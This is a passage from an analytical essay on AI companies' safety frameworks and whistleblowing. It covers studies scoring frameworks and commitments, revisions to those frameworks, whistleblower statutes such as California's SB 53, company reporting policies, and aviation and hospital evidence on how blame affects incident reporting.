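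Critics of such clauses worry that companies will lower their standards together. Each company judges for itself whether it has a "significant lead", and in a close race every company can truthfully say that it doesn't. All of them could then continue, each citing the others, even if all would prefer to stop. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, called its article on the new version *The end of voluntary pauses*. The title was slightly premature, since OpenAI paused some of its training six months later, though only for weeks and after a public incident.

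Anthropic changed its text openly and published extensive reasons. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with unexplained revisions elsewhere. Someone who disagrees with the decision can still identify which promise was removed. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, so it is uncertain how far the policy itself legally binds the company.

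### Scoring the frameworks

Individual disputes could be unrepresentative, since only the worst-worded clauses may attract attention. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, examined 12 companies' frameworks in full. They derived 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% for no mention of the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

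Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. The median score for safeguards against loss of control, the subject of the February dispute, was 6%.

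Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, without clear justification in Stelling and colleagues' view.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: informing law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to external tests | No such commitment |
| Google DeepMind: speed of AI research | Acceleration of, for example, 2x from 2020–2024 rates | Acceleration from "historical rates" |
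| Google DeepMind: the written case that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

The scores mainly reflect what companies wrote, rather than what they did. A company could have strict internal procedures that it doesn't publish, or it could ignore the promises in its framework. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the report that its framework had led people to expect. Stelling and colleagues also did not judge whether the promised processes were good, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that it had set far too high.

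The quotations support the finding that the frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. But the scoring rules also marked discretionary language down, so the low totals are not separate evidence that discretion is harmful. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Its results can also differ widely from those of other methods. It gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

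### Scoring the promises to the White House

A second study comes closer to measuring what companies did. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 indicators and gives each company a 1 on an indicator if there was sufficient public evidence up to the end of 2024, and a 0 if there was not. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

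The scorers' frequent disagreement may be the most useful result for the question of wording. Two of them independently rated all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6%. About half the final scores were 1, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, and the scorers were only about midway between chance and complete agreement. Wang and colleagues name the vagueness of the commitments as a core cause, along with uneven documentation. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams". If two researchers with no stake in the answer can't agree whether a company has done that, the company's own staff are unlikely to do much better.

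Both low and high scores can mislead. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but the companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and they had reasons not to publish evidence about security. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically.

Wang and colleagues also give two figures for their lowest result, the average score for protecting model weights. It is 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 10 out of 48, or 20.8%. The 22.9% figure is therefore wrong, and 17% is more likely.

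Even an accurate score would not show that the promises changed anything, since a company might have done the same without them. OpenAI's 83% here is compatible with its 33% from SaferAI because the first score measures public signs of activity on very broad promises, while the second measures how firmly a document commits the company. Neither score could have been used to predict how OpenAI would read "in conjunction with".

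### Telling adaptation from release pressure

A company should change how it applies its safety framework when it learns something about its models. To outsiders, this can look the same as interpreting the framework conveniently in order to launch a model. Companies probably have mixed motives in most cases, but some kinds of evidence would help to separate them.

The most useful evidence would be a draft or training document from 2025 in which OpenAI made misalignment safeguards conditional on autonomy. Such a record would show that the pressure to release GPT-5.3-Codex could not explain OpenAI's reading, and that the company's only fault was poor drafting. OpenAI has said that it intended the safeguards to be conditional in this way, but it does not appear to have published such a record. It announced the interpretation in the same document as the release, when it was competing to regain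 the lead in AI coding.

A company that adapts its framework should also be able to point to something it has learned that justifies the change. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for its longer testing interval. Its reason for dropping the unilateral pause was largely about competitors. That is a form of release pressure, although Anthropic stated it openly and defended the change on safety grounds. xAI's case is harder to assess. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. The timing looks bad, but xAI had not committed to the draft, and the thresholds may have been badly chosen. An internal analysis that criticised the thresholds before anyone had seen Grok 4's scores would support the view that xAI dropped them because they were flawed.

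A reading that sets back a company's own work is unlikely to have been chosen for convenience. OpenAI said publicly that its new controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026), and the pauses make this believable. Its cautious treatment of Astra therefore looks more like adaptation than its February reading did, since that reading removed an obstacle to a launch. But OpenAI was cautious while journalists and officials were watching, and it released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. The episode is weak evidence of how the company reads a clause when nobody outside knows there is a question.

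Minutes of the Safety Advisory Group's meetings could show whether anyone raised the autonomy condition before the company set a launch date, whether anyone disagreed, and whether the people who decided stood to gain from the release. Outsiders can't normally see these minutes, but a compliance reviewer with access could.

A series of decisions would reveal bias better than any single one. Suppose a company has to interpret eight unclear clauses, and an unbiased interpretation of each is equally likely to permit or delay a release. The chance that all eight would permit it is 1 in 256. Outsiders can't currently do this count fairly, because a company that quietly chooses a strict interpretation attracts no complaints or news stories. If companies logged every interpretation when they made it, including the strict ones, a reviewer could check whether they nearly always interpreted unclear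 clauses in favour of release.

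## How wording decides which concerns staff can raise

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began because OpenAI published its interpretation of its framework, and critics objected to that interpretation. If OpenAI had kept it private, only its own staff could have questioned it. An employee makes several judgements before reporting a problem to anyone with authority, and the wording of the requirement affects each judgement.

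### From noticing to telling

The engineer whose team prepared a release without testing for cyberattacks first has to notice the gap, which is easier if a requirement lists cyberattacks. The engineer then has to judge whether the gap is a problem or an ordinary choice about priorities. An exact requirement settles this for whatever it mentions, while a broad one leaves the engineer to decide.

An engineer deciding whether to raise a concern considers whether a manager will believe it, whether anyone will protect them, and which channel to use. A clear breach of a requirement helps with all three, because the manager can check it, most legal protection covers violations, and compliance departments exist to receive reports of them.

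The table gives invented chances that an employee gets past each step, having got past the ones before it.

| Step | Broad requirement | Exact requirement, danger listed | Exact requirement, danger not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the problem | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Judges that it counts | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Expects to be believed | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Expects protection | 80% | 90% | 60% |
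| Finds a channel | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Flags the problem | 11% | 59% | 3% |

The last row is the product of the five above it. With these numbers, the exact requirement produces more flags overall if it lists more than about 14% of the problems that arise, which is the share p at which 59p + 3(1 − p) equals 11. But it cuts the chance of hearing about an unlisted problem by more than two-thirds. A company that expects its worst problems to be unlisted could reasonably prefer the broad requirement, even though it would hear about fewer problems overall.

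All this assumes that leaving a danger off a list discourages staff from mentioning it. They might instead treat the list as a minimum and keep raising whatever worries them.

### "Out of scope"

The closest evidence from AI work is a small interview study, *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024). It took the phrase "license to critique" from research on companies' environmental standards. That research argued that a standard can make some criticisms legitimate and tacitly rule out the rest, so a company has to give people permission to go beyond the standard.

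Widder and colleagues recruited 16 people from four teams that already discussed the ethics of AI together. Two teams worked for an American technology multinational and one for a European media streaming company. The fourth, an activist group concerned with policing and prison technology, provided a contrast with corporate habits.

Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards that name a user, such as a blind person, or an event, such as random crashes, and discuss the harm that might follow. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the participants separately, asking how the game differed from discussions at work.

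The corporate participants described a boundary they called scope. A colleague who calls a concern out of scope has to show only that it is someone else's business or that the team can't act on it, not that it is wrong. Engineers dismissed some harms as edge cases that would never happen. Discussions moved quickly to technical fixes, which left little room for problems that had no such fix. One participant said that her company's internal tools had a fixed set of questions, for example about the use of protected demographic information, and focused less on effects on society.

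The game widened the range of concerns staff could raise. In one corporate team, the card for random crashes prompted a man to say that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. His teammates worked on physical systems and often discussed safety, but he had never told them. A checklist could presumably include a direct question about such accidents.

Participants doubted that people would be this frank about a real product. One had seen people discuss hypothetical failures freely in training but become defensive when discussing their own project. She also expected resistance if the exercise became part of a compliance process that a team had to complete before release.

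The study can't show how much of this the wording caused. Participants also held back because a manager was present, they were new, or someone had told them they were too negative. One team played the game with its manager and still reported no censorship. The researchers didn't vary the wording of any guideline, and most concerns were about fairness, labour or the climate, so Widder and colleagues warn against generalising the results directly to new settings.

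Widder and colleagues also cite evidence that lists can help people speak. In research on a fairness checklist, some practitioners feared that raising the subject would mark them as troublemakers, but a checklist that named the issue gave them a legitimate reason to raise it. The two findings are compatible, because a list can support someone who raises a listed concern while weakening the position of someone who raises an unlisted one. The checklist came with a warning that completing it would not guarantee fairness. Widder and colleagues doubt that a disclaimer is enough and suggest adding a less predictable element, such as the random cards.

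How well a procedure suits the work may also affect whether staff report errors. In *Readiness to Report Medical Treatment Errors* (2006), Eitan Naveh and colleagues linked hospital staff's readiness to report errors to how suitable they thought the safety procedures were for their work. Suitability is different from specificity, since detailed and vague procedures can each suit the work or fail to. The link is also only a correlation. A well-run department may have both sensible procedures and a manager whom staff trust, and that trust could explain the reporting.

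If something similar holds in AI companies, evaluators could be less likely to report breaches of an exact rule they consider pointless, even though every breach is obvious. Anthropic's old three-month testing interval, which the company later lengthened, may have been such a rule. An evaluator who thinks a deadline is arbitrary has little reason to report a colleague for missing it by three days.

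### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblowing means raising a concern through a protected channel, or with outsiders, when the ordinary line of management has failed or someone bypasses it. Whistleblower protection laws usually define what people may report, so the laws' wording determines what an employee can expect at the fourth step.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that staff who don't know whether the law will protect them have a reason to keep quiet.

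California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, but not those who report a danger that is legal. An engineer in 2024 who thought a model could help someone make a pathogen might not have been able to name any law that releasing the model would break.

A legislature could fill the gap by protecting staff who report that a company has broken its own policy. In their comment on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Each definite promise would give staff something to report, whereas a company with no policy could not be reported for breaking one. They recommended following existing statutes, which base protection on how serious and likely the danger is.

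SB 53 protects reports of certain dangers and reports that a company has broken its published framework. The second protection gives companies the incentive Bullock and Arnold described to keep their frameworks vague, because if a company promises only "appropriate" testing, its staff have little to report.

### What the statutes let staff report

| Law | What staff may report | Belief required | Who may report |
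|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | A violation of law | Reasonable cause | Employees |
| SB 53 | A violation of the act | Reasonable cause | Employees |
| SB 53 | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause | "Covered" employees |
| Proposed federal act | A violation of federal law, a poor response to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security vulnerability | Reasonable belief | Employees, former employees and contractors |
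| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of EU law in the areas it covers, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules | Reasonable grounds | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others |

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the whistleblower law for US federal employees. The word "substantial" rules out trivial hazards, and "specific" rules out general worries about where a technology is heading. The standard probably works well for a faulty brake, but AI staff are often worried about something that nobody has yet measured, so "specific" is harder for them to satisfy than "substantial".

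SB 53 combines this standard with several exact limits. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee who reports a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it results from a catastrophic risk, so the act's threshold of more than 50 people also applies to these reports. Under a literal reading, a danger to 49 people isn't enough. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to one person. SB 53's threshold is also hard to apply, because an engineer has no reliable way to work out whether an untested model endangers 40 people or 4,000.

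Suppose the engineer in the running example wants to tell the Attorney General about the missing cyberattack test. If the company promised this test in its framework, the engineer or any other employee can report a violation of the act. If the company promised only appropriate testing, the engineer can argue that leaving out a whole category of danger was not appropriate. The company would dispute this, but the engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe it.

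The route for reporting dangers is much less useful here. Nobody ran the test, so the engineer has no result that would make the danger specific. Less testing therefore leaves staff with less evidence of a reportable danger. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large, so the engineer would need grounds to think the model might attack someone without meaningful human oversight.

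Who may use this route is also unclear. "Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The engineer is probably covered, but a product manager who happens to read the test file may not be. A contractor hired to attack the model is not covered, although companies often use contractors for that work.

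SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, but is protected from retaliation only if there is reasonable cause for that belief. If an employee reports an honest hunch and their name leaks, they may have no claim under that section, even though they used the channel properly. The channel's strengths are that the company must send the employee monthly updates and tell its board about the reports every quarter.

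The federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader in some ways. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, as well as dangers that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. Its weakness is that staff may report only a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not the danger itself.

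AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) asks Congress to delete those words because the bill does not define them. (AIWI is the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, and CARMA is a research centre on AI risk.) The criticism seems right. An engineer would have to judge the company's response as well as the danger, and might know little about what senior managers had decided. An early warning could also fall outside the definition, because a company that has just learned of a danger has not yet failed to respond.

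The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches, so it does not cover a report of a danger that involves no breach. But it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee who thinks a developer has ignored a serious danger can therefore usually describe that failure as a possible breach.

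Vague requirements may be better for whistleblowers than they first appear. A broad duty makes any particular breach hard to prove, but more kinds of conduct might breach it. If the law protects anyone who reasonably believes there was a breach, the employee doesn't have to prove one. In the February dispute, informed readers disagreed about what the framework required, so an employee who reported a violation would have had a strong claim to reasonable cause even if a court later sided with the company.

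### How the Sarbanes-Oxley standard changed

Whether reasonable belief protects people depends on how judges apply it, a question that has already been disputed in American securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after large accounting frauds, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report conduct that they reasonably believe to be one of several listed kinds of fraud or a breach of securities rules.

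In *Platone v. FLYi* (2006), the US Labor Department's Administrative Review Board ruled against an airline manager who had reported suspicious payments to pilots, because she had not clearly reported a fraud on shareholders. The board said that a report had to relate "definitively and specifically" to a violation listed in the statute, although the statute did not contain those words. Under that standard, an employee who described suspicious facts accurately could lose protection by failing to connect them to the right legal category.

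The board abandoned this test in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011). Two employees of a company that ran clinical trials had reported that colleagues were falsifying data. The board held that employees needed only a reasonable belief that the conduct was a listed violation, and did not have to prove each element of fraud or name the law. It also protected reports of violations that were likely but had not yet happened.

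An evaluator at an AI company might write to a manager, "We told customers that we test for cyberattacks, and we didn't." Under *Platone*, the company's lawyers could reply that the message doesn't mention shareholders. Under *Sylvester*, the evaluator could argue that a reasonable person in the same job would have seen a possible fraud. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the act may already protect AI staff at publicly traded companies whose reports concern fraud or securities rules.

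No court appears to have decided how specific a danger must be under SB 53. Judges could follow *Platone*'s reading of the securities law and require the employee to identify the weapon, the victims and how the harm would happen. Or they could accept a reasonable explanation of why a model might be dangerous. Until a court decides, cautious lawyers will probably tell employees to assume the stricter reading, so the uncertainty may deter some employees from reporting.

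### What the companies' own policies cover

Most staff who raise concerns do so inside their company before going to an authority. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post, cites US Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three-quarters of the agency's whistleblower award recipients had tried to raise the matter internally first. Award recipients are an unusual group, but journalists describe the same pattern. Internal policies therefore influence more decisions than statutes do.

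OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, after a public dispute over exit agreements that seemed to restrict what staff could tell regulators, and revised it in January 2026. The revised policy (OpenAI, 2026) sorts reports into two categories. Misconduct is a violation of law or company policy, or a workplace health and safety risk. An AI safety concern is defined very broadly, as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm.

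| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for good faith | Reasonable belief that it may have occurred | Reasonable belief that the concern needs further attention |
| What OpenAI does | Investigates credible allegations and decides whether there was a violation | Reviews whether the right people decided with sufficient information |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Stated times | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days | None beyond notice when the review ends |

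The broad category makes it easy to raise a concern but does not guarantee a judgement on it. A reviewer may conclude that the proper people made the decision and end the review. They may also pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. The policy asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and adds that disagreement alone does not mean something went wrong. This advice is sensible for a company that has to make hard decisions quickly, but it could also persuade an engineer who is hesitant to report a missing test that the matter is only a disagreement.

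According to the policy, OpenAI may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is "too vague". An exact requirement helps an employee avoid this, because they can name the clause that was breached and the date.

Under OpenAI's policy, a breach of the Preparedness Framework can count as both an AI safety concern and misconduct. The policy lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of an AI safety concern, but it treats intentional violations of AI safety policies and violations of law as misconduct. An unintentional failure to follow the framework might therefore get only a review, unless the framework is also the document that SB 53 makes binding, which OpenAI has left unclear. An employee who disagreed with the company's February reading of "in conjunction with" would have had good arguments for either category, but only misconduct leads to an investigation.

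The policy's European appendix protects good-faith reports of possible breaches of EU law even where it is unclear how to interpret that law. OpenAI could give its American staff the same protection when they report possible breaches of its framework.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers suspected failures to comply with the Responsible Scaling Policy and is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other misconduct fell under policies that were not public when AIWI wrote. Employees can therefore compare the company's conduct with a specific document, but the channel covers only the commitments in that document. Since February 2026, an employee who thinks the company should pause on its own can no longer report a failure to keep the old pledge to do so.

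The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies which of five kinds of concern their policies explicitly covered. Four companies answered this question.

| Concern | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violations of the company's safety framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credible safety concerns that may break no policy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
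| Pressure to compromise safety or suppress concerns | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading statements about AI capabilities or practices | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All four companies said that they protected reports made in good faith or with reasonable cause. But an xAI employee worried about a danger that breaks no law would find no explicit mention of such concerns, and so would face the gap described in the 2024 letter within the company too. The companies answered for themselves, and their answers may be weak evidence of how they handle concerns. For instance, OpenAI told the institute that its whistleblowing function could open investigations independently, but its 2026 policy reserves formal investigation for misconduct.

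Staff may also be unable to enforce some of what policies like these promise. AIWI points out that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights unless their text provides for them and the employment contract does not disclaim them.

### What is known about AI staff

No published study appears to have measured whether more specific safety requirements make staff at AI companies more or less likely to raise a concern. The companies also do not publish the number of concerns staff raise, a figure that would at least give researchers a starting point.

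AIWI says it has survey evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. "Many" could mean a tenth of staff or most of them. If AIWI is right, much of the careful wording in those policies has no effect on behaviour, because people can't rely on a definition they have never read.

AIWI has since begun an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they know of. AIWI also offers interviews and plans to publish a report, but its description of the survey gives no results or sample size. Because respondents choose to take part, the results will probably overrepresent people with strong views about speaking up. The survey could still show which of the five steps stops people most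 often, especially if it asks about particular incidents.

The hypothesis that vague requirements keep staff silent also has to account for their public dissent. Between September and November 2026, AI company staff openly disagreed with their employers, and many of their objections were about the pace of development. They were not alleging a breach, so they could argue that a company was moving too fast without knowing what "adequate" testing means.

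Public dissent doesn't always end a career in the field. According to AIWI, one signatory of the 2024 letter still runs a research team at Google DeepMind, and two former OpenAI employees who signed it now work at Anthropic. Their rare skills and public reputations may have protected them more than any law did. A junior evaluator or a contractor might expect less tolerance. Staff who dissent may also find their next employer more welcoming than their current one.

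Open argument about pace is therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that AI staff are afraid to speak at all. It is much weaker evidence that the engineer with the incomplete test file would feel able to speak up. That concern is small, technical and limited to one release. Few journalists would be interested in it, and colleagues could dismiss it as a matter of judgement. The same engineer might sign an open letter about the speed of the whole industry and never mention the file. An open letter also has other signatories, whereas the engineer would probably have to report the file alone.

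Outsiders cannot tell how often the wording of a requirement keeps staff from raising a concern, because unreported concerns leave no record. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish how often staff use internal channels and what happens to their reports. Large developers in California already have to give their boards similar information every quarter. If they also recorded whether each report cited a specific clause, a broad duty or no requirement at all, they could see whether rewriting a clause changed what staff reported. They would still have to plant known faults, or ask staff later what they had noticed, to learn how much went unreported.

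## How blame and personal liability change reporting

When an engineer emails a manager about a missing cyberattack test, the email is evidence that both of them knew the test was missing. If the model later helps cause a disaster, investigators will read the email and ask why the release went ahead. An engineer or manager who expects this may prefer to raise the problem in conversation, or not at all.

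A vague requirement makes this worry stronger because someone else decides afterwards what was "reasonable". That person knows the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. If only one of fifty warnings raised in June proves correct, it can look decisive afterwards.

Staying silent is also risky for a manager, because hiding a known risk looks worse than openly making a bad decision. Whether recording a risk or staying silent is safer for the manager depends on a few quantities, for which the table gives invented values. In this example, a manager has learned of a flaw with a 10% chance of causing harm. If the manager records the flaw and harm follows, there is a 40% chance that an investigator will call the manager's response unreasonable. If the manager stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone will discover what the manager knew and, if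 so, a 95% chance of blame, or 19% overall.

| What happens | Chance of harm | Chance of blame if harm follows | Overall chance of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager keeps quiet | 10% | 19% | 1.9% |
| The manager records the flaw and nobody fixes it | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| The manager records the flaw and the company reduces the risk | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| The manager records the flaw, has legal protection, and nobody fixes it | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
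| The manager keeps quiet, but discovery is 80% likely | 10% | 76% | 7.6% |

Without legal protection, recording the flaw is safer for the manager only if it brings the chance of harm below about 4.8%. The manager therefore has a selfish reason to record the flaw if they trust colleagues to fix it, but to stay silent if they expect colleagues to do nothing. Protecting people who report, or making silence easier to detect, can reverse the choice to stay silent.

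Unlike the manager, an engineer who reports a risk by email can later say that the decision was someone else's. Liability can therefore lead employees to pass a warning up through the company until it reaches someone who would have preferred not to receive it.

### Denmark's protection for air traffic controllers

The best-known evidence that blame suppresses reports comes from Danish aviation. In 1997, the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by the authority's director of quality and analysis, states that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Controllers also feared sanctions for reporting a loss of separation, when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow.

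A law that took effect in August 2001 changed several things at once. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the terms:

- Reporting became compulsory, and anyone who fails to report can be fined.
- Someone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- Revealing a reporter's identity without authority became an offence.
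- The regulator issued each profession with a list of events it had to report.

If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if they report it too. This makes silence riskier, since the controller can't be sure whether the pilot will report it.

According to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Of these, reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so reporting roughly tripled like for like. Most of the other 900 or so reports presumably concerned events that controllers had not reported before, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure.

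Reports of operational incidents in flight, which already had a reporting system, rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003). The increase lasted. Christensen put the average for all of Danish aviation at about 3,700 reports a year up to early 2007, close to the 3,617 the authority received in 2002.

We can't tell how much of this was due to the immunity, because the duty to report, the fine, the confidentiality and the lists all arrived together. The lists probably explain many of the new reports, since controllers could see from them that a faulty radio link was reportable. Dekker and Laursen write that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in reports, but one of the two works they cite as examples is by the head of incident investigation at Denmark's own air traffic service.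 Controllers in the United States have filed more than 165,000 reports since 2010 under a voluntary programme with a promise of no punishment, according to their union, NATCA (2019). This shows that controllers are willing to use such a programme, but without a count from before 2010 it doesn't show how many would otherwise have kept quiet.

An AI company could copy much of the Danish design by promising not to discipline an evaluator who reports a botched test within 72 hours, and by listing the kinds of fault that staff must report. Detection would be harder to copy, because radar records a loss of separation whether or not the controller mentions it, but no instrument records that a team forgot to test for something.

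### Prosecutions in the Netherlands and Switzerland

In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned their take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a tug pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but imposed no punishment. Reports from Dutch controllers still fell by 50%, according to Eurocontrol figures cited by the journalist Julian Moxon. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, was campaigning for legal protection at the time, and Moxon's article doesn't give the underlying counts. If the figure is right, the prospect of prosecution deterred controllers from reporting even though the court had punished no one.

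Houtman's (2009) master's thesis, *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, also links heavier use of criminal law in Dutch aviation to less willingness to report in some areas. Houtman spent about 20 years in the aviation police before moving to air traffic control. He drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, which are better evidence of what people in the industry feared than of how many reports they didn't file.

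He also recommended that Dutch legislators reconsider an article of the Aviation Act that sets no standard of conduct and so applies to almost any behaviour in aviation. A controller can't tell from such an article what to avoid or which honest report might lead to a charge.

But people may not fear a vague offence until they hear of a case. Houtman described a hypothetical mid-air collision to a pilot training as a flight instructor, and the pilot said she would truthfully tell the police that she hadn't seen the other aircraft. She was appalled to learn that they might arrest her for involuntary manslaughter. Many AI staff probably know as little about their own legal position, so the first prosecution of someone like them could affect reporting more than passing the statute did.

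In 2011, two aircraft began taking off on crossing runways in Zurich, and one stopped in time. *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023) describes the case against Fabian Hummel, the controller. A district court acquitted him in 2016, a higher court convicted him of negligence in 2018, and the Federal Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2019. The prosecutor had used the official safety investigation, whose purpose is to prevent accidents. Hummel's employer, Skyguide, found no grounds to discipline him, according to Airscope's *Conviction of air traffic controller endangers safety culture*, but it could not stop the case.

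In 2013 the second controller cleared the wrong Ryanair aircraft to climb, and the pilot who had asked for permission climbed without it. That pilot's aircraft came within 1.5 kilometres horizontally and 198 metres vertically of a Portuguese airliner, when the minimum distances were 9.26 kilometres and about 305 metres. Nobody was hurt. In June 2019, the Federal Supreme Court upheld the controller's conviction for ordinary negligence, with a suspended penalty of 18,000 Swiss francs. VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), a law firm's analysis, describes this as apparently the first final conviction of a controller in Switzerland. The controller and one of the pilots had reported the incident themselves, according to AIN's *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling* (2019).

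Skyguide warned that such convictions would damage the habit of reporting, but the published totals show no collapse. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, processed 9,995 incidents in 2023 and 12,751 reports in 2024. FOCA says the number has been rising since 2019, the year of the conviction, mainly because of a better reporting culture, the return of air traffic after the pandemic and the jamming of satellite navigation. These totals cover all of aviation and could hide a fall in reports from controllers, but they count against the idea that a single conviction stops people across an industry from reporting.

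### Hospital units and the meaning of a high count

Fear can vary between teams in the same organisation. In 1996, Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts that she had expected well-led units to have fewer errors but found the opposite. Trained investigators looked for errors over six months, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days, depending on the unit, and the rate was higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a rank correlation of 0.74).

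Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal mistakes. In one unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". A nurse in a punitive unit told Edmondson she was made to feel "like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine. Managers in more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

How investigators learned of each error supports this explanation. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while errors that investigators also found in the charts correlated at 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If the better-led units had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown a similar pattern. But with only eight units, the gap between the two correlations could easily have arisen by chance. Staff's answers about whether their unit held mistakes against people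 were also not significantly related to the error rate. Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected.

An AI company that compared its teams by the number of problems they reported could draw the wrong conclusion, because teams may report different shares of their errors. Suppose one team makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first team files 16 reports and the second files 8, although the second made twice as many errors. If managers penalize the first team for its 16 reports, it will learn to report fewer of its errors.

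More reports don't prove that safety has improved. They help only if somebody acts on them, and safety can improve without them. FlightGlobal describes an independent study for Eurocontrol that found European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except the reporting and sharing of incidents.

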